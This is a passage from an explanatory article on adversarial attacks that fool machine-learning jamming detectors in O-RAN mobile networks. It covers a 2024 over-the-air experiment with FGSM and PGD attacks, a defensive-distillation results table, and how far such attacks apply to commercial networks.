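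Chiejina and colleagues sent real radio signals a year later. Their network had one base station, one user device and one jammer, all built with software-defined radios. The xApp decided whether the jammer was disturbing the device's transmissions. The base station used the fastest available format if the xApp found no jamming, and otherwise adapted the format to the conditions.

The researchers tested one version of the detector that used pictures of the spectrum and another that used the signal-to-interference-and-noise ratio, data rate, error rate and transmission format. The attacks in the table could change each input by up to 0.1. The last row shows the accuracy after they retrained the detector with defensive distillation.

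| | Pictures of the spectrum | Four performance figures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 98% | 97.9% |
| Accuracy under attack | 0% | 3.7% |
| Accuracy under attack, with distillation | 96% | 98.3% |

The attack as described makes jammed signals look clean, so it should not affect signals that are already clean. An accuracy of 0% therefore suggests that the researchers counted only jammed signals, or that the attack also made clean signals look jammed.

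In a test of the whole network, the device sent data for 180 seconds and the jammer was active for the last 90. With the jammer hidden from the detector, the base station kept choosing a format too fast for the conditions, so the data rate fell and errors increased. FGSM did slightly more damage than five-step PGD, which had been the stronger attack in the 2023 study. Chiejina and colleagues explain that PGD took longer to alter the newest data in the database. The best attack in a simulation without delays may therefore not be the best in a working network.

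Distillation almost completely restored the detector's performance, but Gajjar and colleagues later overcame the same defence. The jamming signal was very strong, which Chiejina and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

These experiments show that a hostile xApp can alter stored data quickly enough to mislead another xApp, but they provide little evidence about hostile phones. A phone cannot write to the RIC's database. It could influence some of the four performance figures, for instance by transmitting more weakly, but it could not set each one separately as the hostile xApp can. The detector also does not choose a device's cell or divide power among users. The 2024 network had only one user device, so there was no other device for a hostile phone to harm.

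### Use in commercial networks

The practical risk depends on how many operators use a learned policy to choose cells or allocate power. Nowosadko and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most infrastructure still seemed to use fixed rules for connecting a device to several cells. A 2026 survey by Kirana and colleagues describes reinforcement learning as the preferred way to bring machine learning into O-RAN, and lists delay, scalability and differences between networks as key obstacles to reliable deployment. Neither paper reports how many commercial networks use learned control for these decisions.

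The software for such control already exists. Aizikovich and colleagues describe steering traffic by predicted service quality as one of the most common approaches in the O-RAN Software Community. But a public release does not show that an operator uses the software to serve customers.

The conditions a dishonest cell operator would need are easier to document, because companies already share radio equipment. Aizikovich and colleagues cite a British system in which four mobile operators share small indoor cells, as well as sharing agreements in Germany and Spain. These arrangements do not depend on learned traffic steering.

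None of the experiments in the table ran on a commercial network, so they cannot show whether anyone has attacked one. A lack of reported attacks would be weak evidence of safety, because an operator that never checks its measurements would probably attribute poor service caused by an attack to bad reception or a busy cell.
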